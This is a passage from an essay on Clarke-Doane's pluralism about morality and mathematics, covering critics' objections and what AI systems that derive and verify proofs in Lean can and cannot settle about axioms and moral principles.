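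The remaining questions are therefore practical. In set theory, we can ask which concept of a set is most useful for some purpose, and the same mathematician can study theories with and without the axiom of choice. But the bystander has to either turn the trolley or leave it alone. For this reason, Clarke-Doane calls practical questions objective in a way that questions about sets are not, though he denies that any fact answers them.

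### Having to choose

Critics doubt that having to choose makes a question objective. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, calls this need to choose "forced uniqueness". A person who deliberates has to reach a single answer, but someone else might reach a different one, and nothing so far shows that either is correct. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, asks why making a practical choice would commit us to thinking it specially correct. B. L. van der Waerden had to decide whether to include the axiom of choice in each edition of *Modern Algebra*, and he made different decisions in 1937 and 1950. By Clarke-Doane's own account, having to decide didn't make the truth of the axiom an objective question.

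Eklund also argues that pluralism leaves more questions with a single answer than Clarke-Doane suggests. If my word "ought" refers to one particular property, there is one correct answer to whether I ought to turn the trolley, however many similar properties there are. Most of those other properties wouldn't trouble anyone. For example, we could invent a version of "ought" that never applies to helping someone across the street on a Thursday, but nobody would hesitate to help because of it. A rival "ought" is a serious problem only if it could guide other people's decisions as ours guides our own.

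Sarah McGrath, who devised the random-killer case with Thomas Kelly, holds that facts can sometimes settle a question of this kind. If you know that it will rain tomorrow, that settles whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies that we can't derive what we ought to expect from what will happen. He may be right about derivation, but it is hard to see what someone who knows that it will rain still has to decide. Moral facts may not work this way, but the example shows that the idea of a fact settling such a question is at least coherent.

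A better reason to care that moral views conflict in practice is that they affect other people. Two set theorists can use different axioms without getting in each other's way. But Thornwell and Angelina Grimké couldn't both have lived by their principles about slavery, because the law either let a master sell a child away from its mother or it didn't. This explains why people need to resolve moral disagreements more urgently than disagreements about sets, but not which side is right.

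### What AI can derive and check

AI has made it much faster to find out what follows from a set of axioms. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory, one of which proves part of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorization fails there.

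The new theorem gives the average number of members of the class group that return to the starting point when combined with themselves five times, for systems that, like this one, add the square root of a negative number. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that this average is exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted. A team of AI agents called Cogentic produced the arguments with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A week earlier, according to Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026), the same system had produced six papers with no human help beyond the first prompt.

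Cogentic also wrote out the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. 新智元 reported in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) that the proofs passed without any added axioms. We can therefore be very confident that the theorems follow from Lean's standard axioms. But those include a version of the axiom of choice, and we can't learn whether to accept it by checking proofs that may use it.

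So far, no AI result seems to have led mathematicians to adopt or abandon an axiom. More computing power can't settle the continuum hypothesis from the standard axioms, because Gödel and Cohen showed that those axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. AI could still affect the choice of axioms by finding a contradiction in a proposed axiom, which would rule it out. It could also prove from the standard axioms something that mathematicians had previously proved only with a stronger one, as Martin did for infinite games.

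Researchers could also apply Gödel's test of fruitfulness on a large scale by giving a program thousands of known theorems to prove, with and without a new axiom, and measuring how much shorter the proofs became. They would still have to decide how much weight to give shorter proofs, and whether that benefit outweighs any strange consequences of the axiom or a conflict with an intuition like the one about Freiling's darts.

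A computer can check some moral arguments too. Suppose we give it these premises:

1. Any lie that saves a life is permissible.
2. The man's lie to the hospital saved his brother's life.

The program can confirm that the two premises imply that the man's lie was permissible. Most of us reject that conclusion because the next patient on the list died, so we give up the first premise. The program can show that we can't keep both premises and reject the conclusion, but not which of these three judgments to change. Moral principles are no worse off here than the axiom of choice, since a program can check what follows from the axiom but not whether an unwelcome consequence is reason to give it up.

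Moral arguments, however, are harder to put into a form that a computer can check. When Nokhiz and colleagues translated language models' moral answers into logic, they counted as contradictory some answers that a person could easily hold together. Moral arguments also usually depend on facts that no proof can establish, such as whether slaves were content. Knight points out that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts alone, so at least one premise has to be a moral judgment.

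The mathematical and moral cases differ most in how their consequences can be checked. A program that derives a thousand results about particular whole numbers from a new axiom can often check them by calculation, without using the axiom. If it derives as many verdicts from a principle about lying, someone still has to judge whether each of those lies would be wrong.
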